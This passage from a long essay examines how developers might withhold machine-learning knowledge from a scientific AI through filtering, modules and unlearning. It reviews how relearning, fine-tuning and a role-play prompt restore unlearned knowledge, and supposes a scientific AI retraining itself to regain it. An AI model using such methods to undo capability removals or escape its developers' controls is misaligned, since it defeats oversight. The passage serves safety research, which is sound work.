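| Shilov and colleagues | Biology | Deleted module | 92 million tokens |
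| Glarou and Jaggi | Medicine | Filtering | 0.10 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Medicine | Filtering and suppression | 2.09 million tokens |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | Filtering | At most about 80 dollars of computing |

Glarou and Jaggi's figures may be so low partly because their models were trained mostly on educational web pages. A little extra training may have closed much of the gap by teaching the models the style of medical papers, before they learned much medicine. Even after the extra training, their suppressed model still did worse on medical exam questions than the model trained on filtered documents.

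Suppression would be riskier for machine learning than for medicine. The medical documents overlapped with biology, and suppressing them made the model worse at biology. Machine-learning documents overlap with linear algebra, probability and programming, and pushing a scientific AI away from these could do real damage. A developer might suppress only documents about large training runs, which overlap less with physics.

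O'Brien and colleagues argue that an attacker's main obstacle is finding good data, since the dataset and tests from which they took their documents cost more than $200,000 to make. This defence largely disappears for machine learning, because anyone can download papers, textbooks and working code for free. Fine-tuning a language model also takes some machine-learning skill, so the people most interested in restoring the removed knowledge would also be the people best able to do it. Keeping the weights private would therefore matter more than the choice of filter.

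### How far the results apply to machine learning

O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filtering works for scientific knowledge that is precise and comes from a small subset of the training documents. They suggest it fails to prevent toxic language or a willingness to help with harmful requests because a model doesn't need precise knowledge for either. If they are right, some parts of machine learning are much better candidates for filtering than others.

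The details of how to run a training job on thousands of chips fit the description fairly well. They are precise, few documents contain them, and those documents use distinctive terms. These terms also help a filter avoid flagging unrelated text, so most of what it flags can still be relevant even when the subject is rare. Named concepts fit less well. A keyword screen for them would include "transformer", which is also a piece of electrical equipment, and "epoch", which is also a unit of geological time. Requiring two terms per document, as O'Brien and colleagues did, would help, but a great many scientific papers and code files would still reach the classifier.

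Virology is also easier to isolate than machine learning because people mention it in passing much less often. The experiments with unlabelled text suggest that a module would work better than a filter when there are many passing mentions, but researchers have only tested modules on subjects that are narrower than machine learning or, like Spanish, much easier to distinguish from the rest of the training data.

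The largest gap is in the tests, because most of these studies measured multiple-choice answers or text prediction, which reveal little about skills such as diagnosing a failing training run. Rathi and Radford also acknowledge that their classifier detects words related to medical knowledge, and that some text may improve a model's ability without containing those words. In machine learning, for example, a bug report about a weather simulation might teach a model how to track down a numerical error.

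## Unlearning after training and how quickly the knowledge returns

A company that already has a capable general model may not want to pay for pretraining again to get a scientific AI. Unlearning is a cheaper option, in which the developer trains the finished model a little further so that it gets worse at machine learning but stays good at everything else. It also needs far fewer labels than filtering. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) reports labelling under 0.01 percent of the pretraining data in its experiments. However, a little more training usually brings the machine-learning knowledge back.

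### Training a model to do worse

Ordinary training lowers the loss on all text. A very common form of unlearning, gradient difference, raises the loss on the forget set and holds it down on the retain set:

$$L(\theta) = -L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \alpha\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

A larger $\alpha$ protects the retained subjects more. For a scientific AI, the forget set might contain papers and code about training language models, and the retain set might contain physics, chemistry and ordinary programming.

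The loss on the forget set has no upper limit, so training can go on pushing the model away from those texts long after its answers have become useless. Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, makes the push fade. It is one of six methods audited by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?* If $p_0$ is the original model's probability for an unwanted answer $y$ to a question $x$, and $p_\theta$ is the current model's, the loss is

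$$L_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}\right)\right],$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Once the answer has become much less likely than it was, the loss is close to zero and training has little left to gain.

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, acts on the model's internal activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. The method goes back to Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, who also wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to test it. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) gives the objective as

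$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big\| M_\theta(t) - c\,u \big\|^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\big\| M_\theta(t) - M_0(t) \big\|^2 .$$

Here $M_\theta(t)$ is the activation at token $t$ in the model under training, $M_0(t)$ is the same activation in the original model, $u$ is a fixed random direction and $c$ sets how far to push. Training moves the activations on forget-set text towards the same random point, whatever the text is about, and leaves those on other text where they were. The later layers then receive noise when the subject comes up. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) shows that this lowers the model's confidence in its next token, so its answers turn out wrong or nonsensical.

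Li, Pan and colleagues tested a first version of the method, which pushed activations in the direction from "expert" to "novice" instead of a random one. A model with seven billion weights fell from 65.5 to 29.3 percent on the biology questions, where guessing scores 25, and lost only 1.5 points on a broad test of general knowledge. On a larger model, an automated search for a prompt that would bring back the removed knowledge still produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps, while the same search succeeded within 50 steps on the model before unlearning. But the small overall loss on the broad test included large losses in introductory virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the removed ones. For machine learning, the closest subjects would include statistics and numerical programming, which a scientific AI needs.

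### How a model can lose the answers and keep the knowledge

All these objectives reward a change in what the model does with certain text. None of them measures what is left in the weights, and a model can become less likely to give an answer without losing the underlying knowledge. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, a progress report on several hundred small experiments, gives the example "The capital of France is Paris". A model could stop producing this sentence by forgetting the fact, by forgetting what "capital" means, or by forgetting that a noun often follows "is". When the researchers made a model unlearn that Paris is the capital of France, it also unlearned that Rome is the capital of Italy, about 75 percent as strongly. They suspect that the unlearning had mostly disrupted the model's understanding of the English word "capital". If so, a little training on capitals in general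 could restore both facts.

RMU has a similar weakness. According to *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, once the model detects an unwanted concept, its activations become distorted for every later token in the prompt. The underlying knowledge may still be intact. This distortion would also be awkward in a scientific AI, because mentioning a neural network in the first line of a question about a superconductor might spoil the model's answer.

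### Deeb and Roger's test

To find out whether knowledge has gone or is merely hidden, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition of removal. Take a question that nobody could answer by reasoning, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If the true answer had been the other one, the weights after unlearning should be no different, apart from the randomness of training. In symbols, with $Y$ for the answer and $U(\theta)$ for the weights after unlearning,

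$$I\big(U(\theta);\, Y\big) = 0,$$

which says that the weights carry no information about the answer. Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real model, so they estimate it with the test that Roger's essay describes: unlearn a set of independent facts, retrain the model on some of them and question it about the rest. They split the facts at random into five groups of 157 questions each, retrained on four groups with the right answers, and tested the model on the fifth.

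Learning the year of one event doesn't tell a model the year of another, so if its score on the held-out fifth group recovers, the answers must have come from the weights. To check this, Deeb and Roger ran the same retraining on invented birthdays that a model had never seen. The best score on the held-out birthdays was 31.2 percent, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing.

They used four datasets:

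- twentieth-century events and their years;
- broad categories of school and university subjects, chosen to share little with one another;
- the WMDP questions, without those that test skills or repeat a fact;
- random birthdays for invented people, which the model first learned through fine-tuning.

On the first three, which test knowledge from pretraining, they tried gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. After retraining, the unlearned model always reached at least 88 percent of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. That ratio slightly overstates the recovery because it counts lucky guesses. If the original scored 75 percent, the unlearned model would score 66 percent, which is about 82 percent of the original's accuracy above chance. Most of the knowledge was still there, and much of it came back even when they unlearned so aggressively that the model's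 score on other subjects fell to 25 percent.

The results were different for the birthdays, where the model recovered less than 35 percent of its accuracy after gradient difference and training on wrong answers, which is close to guessing. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. If so, machine-learning knowledge from pretraining would be harder to remove than a company's internal documents added later. This would help the proposal in one respect, since unpublished results are among the most important things to withhold. But the finding rests on a single dataset of simple facts.

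The test can show that unlearning failed, but passing it doesn't prove that unlearning worked, because a method might hide each fact in a different part of the network. Retraining on some facts would then leave the others hidden. The test also can't measure skills, because they are hard to divide into independent pieces. Deeb and Roger make this point about coding, and it also applies to diagnosing a failing training run.

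### Gaps that refill

One commenter worried that even perfect removal of Harry Potter knowledge might leave a gap that a little fine-tuning could fill. This possibility makes a fast recovery hard to interpret. The commenter suggested filling the gap with invented material. In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger replies that this has to be done with care, because if a developer replaced every fact with its opposite, an attacker who noticed could reverse the answers.

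A better way to test for leftover knowledge is to compare the unlearned model with one trained from scratch without the subject. Both models get the same fine-tuning, and researchers measure which recovers the subject faster. Both have the same gap to fill, so any extra speed in the unlearned model has to come from what remains in its weights. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) uses this comparison for knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts.

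Lee and colleagues tested how quickly language models relearn what they have unlearned, under conditions that favoured unlearning as much as possible. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English one until their outputs were practically the same in both languages. But when they fine-tuned both models on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. They found the same with models that had learned multiplication and division and then imitated one that knew only addition and subtraction. A model can therefore produce practically the same outputs as one that never learned a subject, and still learn that subject faster.

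### Later audits

Changing the prompt can sometimes recover unlearned knowledge without further training. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tried this on several models. In one case, the developer had trained a model to say it did not know about 30 famous people. On questions about some of them, the model's score for overlap with the correct answer fell from 0.794 before unlearning to 0.456 after. Adding an instruction to play an absolutely obedient agent raised the score to 0.805, so the model still had the knowledge.

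Other models in the same audit resisted prompts better. One had learned about invented authors through fine-tuning and then unlearned ten of them with NPO. Its score fell from 0.732 to 0.264, and no prompt raised it above 0.304. This fits Deeb and Roger's finding about birthdays, and it suggests that the many unlearning papers that test on invented people may overstate how robust unlearning is. Prompts are also a mild test. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) reports that relearning is substantially more aggressive than attacks that use prompts. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), every unlearning method tested failed against at least one attack, and fine-tuning was especially effective.

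To find out why unlearned knowledge returns, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, built models in which they knew which weights held the knowledge. They took made-up people, with phone numbers, email addresses and driving licences, from an existing dataset and divided them into six groups. The text about each group could change only its own randomly chosen 5 percent of the trainable weights. They then ran leading unlearning methods and checked which weights had changed. The methods suppressed the unwanted answers well, but they were very imprecise about which weights they changed, and the information could still resurface. When Boglioni and colleagues limited a simple gradient method to the weights that held the information, it erased the information and resisted attempts to bring it back.

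Removing knowledge from a trained model seems possible when the developer knows where it is stored. But Boglioni and colleagues knew this only because they had arranged its location during training, much as a developer does with a removable module. Nobody knows where a model trained in the ordinary way stores its machine-learning knowledge.

### Unlearning single scientific claims

In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tested unlearning on claims from research papers, which are closer to scientific knowledge than an isolated fact like a phone number. They took papers from *Dolma*, part of the training data of the OLMo models, and used a language model to extract each paper's main claims. This gave 170 claims from computer science, 127 from medicine and 141 from retracted papers. They wrote several questions about each claim, split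 them into two sets, unlearned one set and tested the model on both. If unlearning had removed the claim itself, scores should have fallen on both sets.

The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers before and after, and the score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge.

| Model, claims and method | Questions used for unlearning | Other questions on the same claims | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
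| OLMo, computer science, gradient difference | 94.2 → 58.2 | 89.2 → 88.2 | 58.8 → 56.4 |
| Llama, medicine, gradient difference | 71.9 → 55.8 | 56.5 → 56.1 | 64.8 → 63.9 |
| Llama, medicine, NPO with a retain set | 71.9 → 26.7 | 56.5 → 15.4 | 64.8 → 47.3 |
| Llama, retracted papers, NPO with a retain set | 84.6 → 33.1 | 76.2 → 12.8 | 64.8 → 51.1 |

In the top two rows, the model unlearned particular questions but kept the claims. The bottom two rows look like real forgetting because the effect carried over, but general knowledge fell by 14 to 17 points. Paul and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly suppress the examples they train on. The computer science papers are probably the closest this evidence comes to machine-learning knowledge, and the model kept their claims even though no one tried to restore them. A developer would need to remove many thousands of such claims.

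*What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026), the closest case to engineering practice, aims to make a model unlearn outdated programming functions. The model should stop completing code with the old function but still know unrelated functions and program as well as before. A developer could use the same approach on the functions that spread a training run over many chips. The model would lose the function names but might still know what the functions were for.

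### Methods that claim to resist relearning

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, gives one explanation for why relearning is so easy: NPO leaves the model at a sharp minimum of the loss, where the small weight changes made by relearning are enough to undo the unlearning. Some newer methods therefore look for weights that still do badly on the forget set after whichever small change would most improve performance on it. Others simulate the attack by letting a copy of the model relearn the subject and then unlearning what the copy recovers.

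*Unlearning Needs to be More Selective* combines such rehearsal with a rule that protects other abilities. The developer computes two changes for every weight, one that would worsen performance on the forget set and one that would improve it on the retain set, and updates the weight only if both changes are in the same direction. This reportedly beat the best earlier method by 40 percent. Roger found the results on the WMDP questions surprisingly weak, and he thinks methods of this type do poorly against attacks that weren't rehearsed in training. He has some evidence for this, because he and Deeb restored the knowledge in a model protected by an earlier technique, RepNoise, by searching more thoroughly for the right training settings.

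*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tests a newer protection against relearning, again on the WMDP biology questions. After unlearning with NPO alone, a model answered 26 percent correctly. Fine-tuning on only 60 examples from the forget set raised this to 63 percent, close to the 65.5 percent that Li, Pan and colleagues had measured for the same model before any unlearning. With the new protection, fine-tuning on 60 examples raised it to only 36 percent. The protection helps against a small attack, but 60 examples are a weak test of how it would hold up against a determined attacker. Deeb and Roger retrained on 628 questions, and O'Brien and colleagues used about 300 million tokens against their filtered models.

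The method with the strongest evidence replaces the old weights instead of repairing them. After unlearning, Lee and colleagues trained a new network, starting from random weights, to imitate the unlearned model's outputs. Companies already use this technique, called distillation, to make smaller and cheaper models. The new network learned the wanted abilities but mostly did not learn the ones that unlearning had hidden. It also relearned the forbidden subject far more slowly than the unlearned model did, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

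Starting from random weights is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model only partly before repairing it by imitation:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N .$$

Here $N$ is random noise, and $\alpha$ now sets how much of the old network to destroy. More damage takes more computing power and gives more protection. At the strongest setting, the model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 percent of the computing power that retraining took. Roger expects this kind of scrubbing to be more promising than rehearsal when the developer can't predict the attack.

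A developer could unlearn machine learning from a large general model and distil the result into a scientific AI. Compared with filtering, this would mostly reduce the labelling needed, since it would still take a lot of computing. The results also depend on how cleanly the unlearning separates the subjects. RMU did worse than another method at separating multiplication from addition, and distilling its model gave weaker protection. English and Korean are much easier to tell apart than physics and machine learning, and the bilingual model had only 100 million weights. But Lee and colleagues found that the method also helped on the WMDP questions.

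Filtering and removable modules are still more durable than unlearning without distillation. When Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned their models on biology, 50 steps undid the unlearning method RMU, while recovering the knowledge lost with a deleted module took 350.

### Who would do the relearning

How much this matters depends on who can retrain the model. Someone who steals the weights can do whatever the researchers did in these experiments, and *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* and the discussion below it treat resistance to an attacker with full access and decent resources as hopeless. But a thief who wants help with AI research could download an open-weight model instead. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) puts these models only six to twelve months behind the leading closed ones, and nobody has removed machine-learning knowledge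 from most of them. Stealing a scientific AI and restoring its machine-learning knowledge makes sense only if it is much more capable than anything the thief can download.

A customer might do the same without stealing anything, if the company lets customers fine-tune the model on its servers. Because the company still holds the weights, it could make the model unlearn the subject again after the fine-tuning and before the model goes into service, as Li, Pan and colleagues suggest. That would remove the customer's machine-learning gains along with the restored knowledge, and perhaps some of the chemistry the customer paid for.

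The developer is the most likely to restore the knowledge, and could do it by accident. After unlearning, a scientific AI would go through further training on new papers, laboratory data and code. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* notes that fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated tasks can undo unlearning. Researchers call this benign relearning, and they disagree about what causes it. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark, pointed to shared subject matter. In its tests, descriptions of Harry Potter restored more knowledge of Harry Potter than general text about wizards did, and filler text restored the least.

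Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, noticed that models given larger sets of text had also been trained for longer. When they gave each set the same number of training steps and recorded the best score along the way, most of the difference disappeared. On Harry Potter, even meaningless Latin filler worked about as well as the other texts. They argue that the form of the sentences matters more than the subject. In one experiment, a model had unlearned the full names of ten invented authors. Training it on questions about where one of them was born, with his name in the answer, did little to bring back the missing names, but questions that asked for the full names of other authors, in the same wording, brought them back quickly.

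If similarity of form is what brings unlearned knowledge back, fine-tuning on scientific code is worrying. A script that fits an interatomic potential loads some examples, computes a loss, differentiates it and updates the weights. A script that trains a language model has the same structure, often with the same function names. Fine-tuning on the first kind of script might therefore restore what the model once knew about language models, even if the developer removed every mention of them from the new data. This extrapolates from results on questions about invented authors, and nobody seems to have tested it on code. Yoon and colleagues also found that rewriting the forget set in many different forms before unlearning partly remedies the problem. Developers could do this with code by varying the programming style.

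Filtered models may behave differently, since O'Brien and colleagues found that fine-tuning on Wikipedia did not restore the biology they had filtered out. A developer could test this for machine learning by training an unlearned model and a filtered one on the same scientific code, then testing both on how to train a language model. Equal improvement would mean that the code was teaching the subject, while greater improvement in the unlearned model would mean that the code was restoring knowledge that unlearning had not removed.

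A system that can start training runs could relearn the missing knowledge by itself. No published experiment seems to have tested whether a model would do this, but AI agents already work on closely related problems. *DiscoGen* (2026), which generates research tasks for AI agents, includes tasks in which the agent designs the loss function used to make a language model forget. To retrain itself, a scientific AI would need a copy of its own weights, computing power, and text on the missing subject. It would also need to know that further training can restore knowledge, which is itself machine-learning knowledge. But a scientific AI that repairs its own interatomic potentials already knows how to fine-tune a small network, and fine-tuning a large one is not very different. Denying it access to its own weights is therefore a more dependable precaution than relying on it not to make that connection.

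## Whether the model could work out machine learning for itself

A scientific AI with no text on machine learning and no access to its own weights could still try to rebuild the subject from the knowledge it keeps. Physics is a good starting point, because physicists already use the central calculation of neural-network training under the name "adjoint method".

### Backpropagation as physics

Suppose an oceanographer has a simulation that moves forward in small time steps and depends on a million unknown numbers, such as the roughness of each patch of sea floor. Its results don't match the measurements, and the oceanographer wants to know which way to change each number. Changing them one at a time would take a million extra runs. The adjoint method finds all million answers with one run forwards and one calculation backwards, which together take only a few times as much computation as an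 ordinary run.

A simulation with two steps and two unknown numbers, $w_0$ and $w_1$, is enough to see how this works:

$$x_1 = \tanh(w_0 x_0), \qquad x_2 = \tanh(w_1 x_1).$$

The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. With $x_0 = 1$, $w_0 = 0.5$ and $w_1 = 2$, the run gives $x_1 \approx 0.462$ and $x_2 \approx 0.728$. If the measured value is 0, the loss is $\tfrac12 x_2^2 \approx 0.265$.

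A physicist would treat the two steps as constraints and give each one a Lagrange multiplier, an extra variable that mechanics courses teach for problems with constraints:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12 x_2^2 + \lambda_1\big(\tanh(w_0 x_0) - x_1\big) + \lambda_2\big(\tanh(w_1 x_1) - x_2\big).$$

As long as both equations hold, both brackets are zero, so $\mathcal{L}$ equals the loss whatever the multipliers are. The physicist can therefore choose multipliers for which small changes in $x_1$ and $x_2$ leave $\mathcal{L}$ unchanged. The derivative of $\tanh z$ is $1 - \tanh^2 z$, so this condition gives

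$$\lambda_2 = x_2 \approx 0.728, \qquad \lambda_1 = \lambda_2\,(1 - x_2^2)\,w_1 \approx 0.684.$$

The calculation runs backwards, because $\lambda_1$ depends on $\lambda_2$. The effect of each unknown number on the loss then follows directly:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_1} = \lambda_2\,(1 - x_2^2)\,x_1 \approx 0.16, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_0} = \lambda_1\,(1 - x_1^2)\,x_0 \approx 0.54.$$

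Both $w_0$ and $w_1$ should decrease, and a small change in $w_0$ affects the loss more than three times as much as the same change in $w_1$. Subtracting a tenth of each gradient from the corresponding value lowers the loss from 0.265 to about 0.232.

This derivation uses nothing from machine learning, but if the $x$ values are layer outputs and the $w$ values are weights, it is exactly backpropagation in a network with two layers of one neuron each. A model that can fit an ocean simulation to data can therefore train a neural network once it has the idea of building one.

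Engineers in optimal control, the theory of how to steer a system along the best path, were using this backward calculation by about 1960. Henry Kelley and Arthur Bryson, for example, applied it to flight paths. It became the usual way to train neural networks only in the second half of the 1980s. Slow computers explain part of that delay, but the history suggests that people can know the formula for a long time without developing the rest of machine learning from it. The delay would presumably be much shorter for a scientific AI that already fits small neural networks to the forces between atoms.

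### What the derivation leaves open

The same mathematics also warns about some network designs. Each backward step multiplies $\lambda$ by $w(1 - x^2)$, which is about 0.94 in the example. If the factor were 0.5, fifty layers would shrink the gradient more than a million billion times, and the first layers would hardly learn. A physicist could even guess the remedy, because simulations usually add a small change to the current state instead of replacing it:

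$$x_{k+1} = x_k + h\,f(x_k, w_k).$$

When $h$ is small, each factor in the backward calculation is close to 1. Neural network designers call this a residual connection, and transformers have them throughout.

Theory is much less help after that. The argument gives no reason to choose the transformer over the many other networks one could build from the same parts. It also doesn't show how to train the network, such as how quickly to reduce the step size during a run or how to mix different sorts of text.

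No one can derive the exponents of scaling laws from it either, so developers have to measure them. Suppose the loss falls as $C^{-\alpha}$, where $C$ is the computing power. Over a hundredfold increase in $C$, the loss falls to 79 percent of its starting value if $\alpha$ is 0.05 and to 76 percent if it is 0.06. A noisy set of small experiments could easily miss the difference. Over a millionfold increase, the figures are 50 and 44 percent, and a laboratory that guessed wrong could waste a great deal of money.

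Re-deriving this part of the subject therefore takes experiments, and the amount of computation they need varies enormously. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes the largest vintage model its makers know of, which has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. The table applies the rule to talkie, as a middle point, and to two invented runs, assuming a chip that manages 400 trillion useful operations a second.

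| Training run | Weights | Tokens | Operations | Time on one chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small test | 100 million | 2 billion | $1.2 \times 10^{18}$ | 50 minutes |
| Talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion | $2.0 \times 10^{22}$ | 1.6 years |
| Very large model | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ | 9,500 years |

A chemistry laboratory with a few good chips could run dozens of the small tests in a day. These tests are enough to compare network designs and find out that a transformer learns language well, but they reveal little about the problems of much larger runs.

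### Faster search, and knowing that it can be done

Someone who expects the model to re-derive machine learning can reply that history is a poor guide. People took decades partly because they think slowly, and partly because for much of that time they didn't know whether neural networks would ever work well. A capable AI would search faster, and its own existence would prove that such a system can be built.

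Faster thinking helps only with the part of research that consists of thinking. If a share $e$ of a project's time goes on waiting for experiments, a researcher who thinks $s$ times as fast finishes the whole project faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{e + (1 - e)/s}.$$

When half the time is spent waiting for experiments, an AI that thinks a hundred times as fast doesn't quite double the pace of research. It could shorten the waiting by running many small experiments at once or by choosing them better. Running more at once takes more chips, and the developer decides how many the AI gets. Choosing better experiments is harder to limit, because a scientific AI is meant to do that.

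Knowing that AI is possible would probably help the model more with the ideas than with the details. A system that knows it is a program that learned from text already knows that AI can be made this way, which is the question people spent the most years on. It may also know that it runs on chips built to multiply matrices, which suggests that the program mostly multiplies matrices.

Whether a filtered model would understand what it is depends on what remains in its training text. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a language model of classical Chinese that explained "artificial intelligence" with Buddhist ideas of wisdom and karma, and the internet in terms of manufacturing quotas under the Qing dynasty. Its answers were grammatically flawless but completely wrong, which shows that a model can know the name of something without knowing how it works. But a scientific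 AI would be trained on modern physics papers that mention neural networks, and its users would tell it a good deal about itself, so a developer shouldn't count on it being this ignorant.

### Unlearning an algorithm and asking for it back

Robert Yang's *Unlearning as Ablation* proposes a direct test of whether a model can re-derive a result it has unlearned. The researcher chooses a result, makes a model unlearn it together with everything that implies it, and checks that none of it remains. The model then gets only permitted axioms and tools, and has to produce the result in a form that a computer can verify, such as a formal proof or a program that passes hidden tests. Yang reported no experiment but suggested starting with the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, a fast way to find a word in a long text.

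Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) have since run a version of it in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* They chose 20 classic computer science algorithms, including KMP, and made each of three models with 4 to 12 billion weights unlearn one algorithm at a time, by rewarding readable answers that revealed nothing about it. They then gave the model programming problems whose time limits required a program about as efficient as the unlearned algorithm. The model could run code, and after a failed attempt a second copy of it commented on what had gone wrong. Each model made 128 attempts per algorithm at each of three levels of help.

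The table gives the average percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| Model | Before unlearning, no hint | After unlearning, no hint | After, with a general hint | After, with step-by-step instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 80.7 | 30.1 | 38.8 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 38.0 | 6.6 | 13.3 | 46.6 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 80.3 | 35.2 | 40.5 | 73.2 |

Without hints, none of the models ever recovered nine of the 20 algorithms, including KMP. Difficulty explains much of the pattern. Of the 12 algorithms that a programming site rates as fairly easy, at least one model recovered 11, while none recovered any of the six rated harder. The easy one they all missed was Moore's voting algorithm, which finds the item that makes up more than half of a list by going through the list once, keeping one candidate and a counter. Qwen3-4B-Thinking recovered it on every attempt when given step-by-step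 instructions. Many machine-learning ideas are also short and easy to follow once explained, but their simplicity may be a poor guide to how easily a model would find them.

This result also bears on the argument from existence, because the models were told that an efficient method existed and how fast it had to be. One task, for example, was to find a shortest-path method whose running time grows with the square of the number of points. The models therefore had at least as much information as an AI given only the fact that AI is possible, and they still failed on nearly half of the algorithms.

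Comments from a much stronger model raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's success rate from 20.5 percent without comments to 36.6 percent, but it recovered the same 10 algorithms either way. Revision rarely added a new algorithm after the first two to five rounds. Starting again from scratch was more promising, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that success depends on the direction a model takes at the beginning of an attempt. If that holds for larger systems, thousands of independent attempts would be a greater concern for a developer than one long attempt.

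The recoveries may overstate how much the models reinvented, because unlearning often leaves knowledge behind. Judging by the test questions, all three models had forgotten Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds shortest routes, the least. Gemma solved the Dijkstra problems 88.3 percent of the time after unlearning, up from 52.3 percent before, which looks more like surviving knowledge than reinvention. The experiment was also easier than Yang's full proposal, because it removed one algorithm's description and left neighbouring algorithms in place. Withholding machine learning would remove many connected ideas at once.

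However, failures may partly reflect damage from the unlearning. The models kept most of their general programming ability, though Gemma's average score on a mathematics competition fell from 82.2 to 68.0 percent. Zhao and colleagues also tried a milder method, stopping models from writing the names of algorithms without changing their weights. Success rates fell by 28 and 39 percent in the two smaller models tested, and by 19 and 21 percent in models with 27 and 31 billion weights. These models depended heavily on an algorithm's name even when they still had the knowledge, but the larger ones depended on it less.

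A leading scientific AI would be far more capable than any of these models. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine et al., 2026) mentions two results from 2026 to which frontier models contributed: a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra, and a construction for the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. No text contained the answers. It would be unwise to assume that a leading scientific AI couldn't reinvent KMP, or the transformer, just because a model with 4 billion weights failed to.

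### Models that never had the knowledge

In principle, vintage models avoid the problem of leftover knowledge because they have nothing to unlearn. Talkie's training text is older than the digital computer, but Lagrange multipliers and the chain rule were already standard mathematics. The adjoint derivation could therefore be worked out from that text, though nobody seems to have asked talkie for it.

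Levine and colleagues did test whether vintage models could pick up programming. They put randomly chosen Python functions in the prompt, then gave the models 100 attempts at each problem in HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. They compared each vintage model with a modern one of the same design trained on web text, which includes code. The vintage models did much worse, although they improved slowly and steadily with more training computation. Every correct answer was either a one-line program, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to an example.

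The most interesting success was a program to decode a simple cipher. The prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. But writing this decoder is still very far from reinventing a subject, and the encoder already contained nearly all of the answer.

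Levine and colleagues also trained a modern twin of talkie on web text, with the same design and the same amount of training computation. Talkie scored lower on average on standard tests. Removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the difference, and the two models did about equally well on basic language and arithmetic. This is mildly encouraging for the proposal, since a model can apparently lack almost a century of knowledge and keep some general abilities. The rest of the difference is hard to interpret because talkie's training text is full of scanning errors. In a controlled test, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old texts learned only 30 percent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised this to about 70 percent.

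The filter behind talkie also leaked. Levine and colleagues built a classifier to remove documents containing words and phrases from later periods, but an earlier version of talkie with 7 billion weights had still learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and his New Deal laws. The larger model learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts can get into the training data through misdated documents or later introductions to old books. Anyone who claims that a vintage model rediscovered something will first have to rule out such leaks. The failure is also discouraging for a filter meant to remove machine-learning knowledge, because it is usually easier to tell when a document was written than whether it teaches machine learning.

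When people asked talkie about the future, it mostly extended the world it had read about. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie described a 2026 with railways across Europe and steamships that take ten days from London to New York. Levine and colleagues measured how surprising almost 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to talkie. Surprise rose for events after 1930, most noticeably for those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

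*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares how many bits models need to encode each byte of text from before and after their cutoff dates, where fewer bits mean better prediction. Talkie needs 41 percent more bits for later text, and a model with a 1913 cutoff needs 30 percent more. But Llama 3.1, with a 2023 cutoff, needs 42 percent more. The increase therefore doesn't seem to track how much a model would have to discover for itself, and may depend more on the kinds of text compared than on their dates.

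The harder test would be a real discovery. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could find general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Levine and colleagues treat this as an open question. They estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. If they are right, a model trained only on English text from before 1931 can't come close to today's leading systems, so its failure to make such a discovery would prove little about a modern scientific AI.

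### Inference during training

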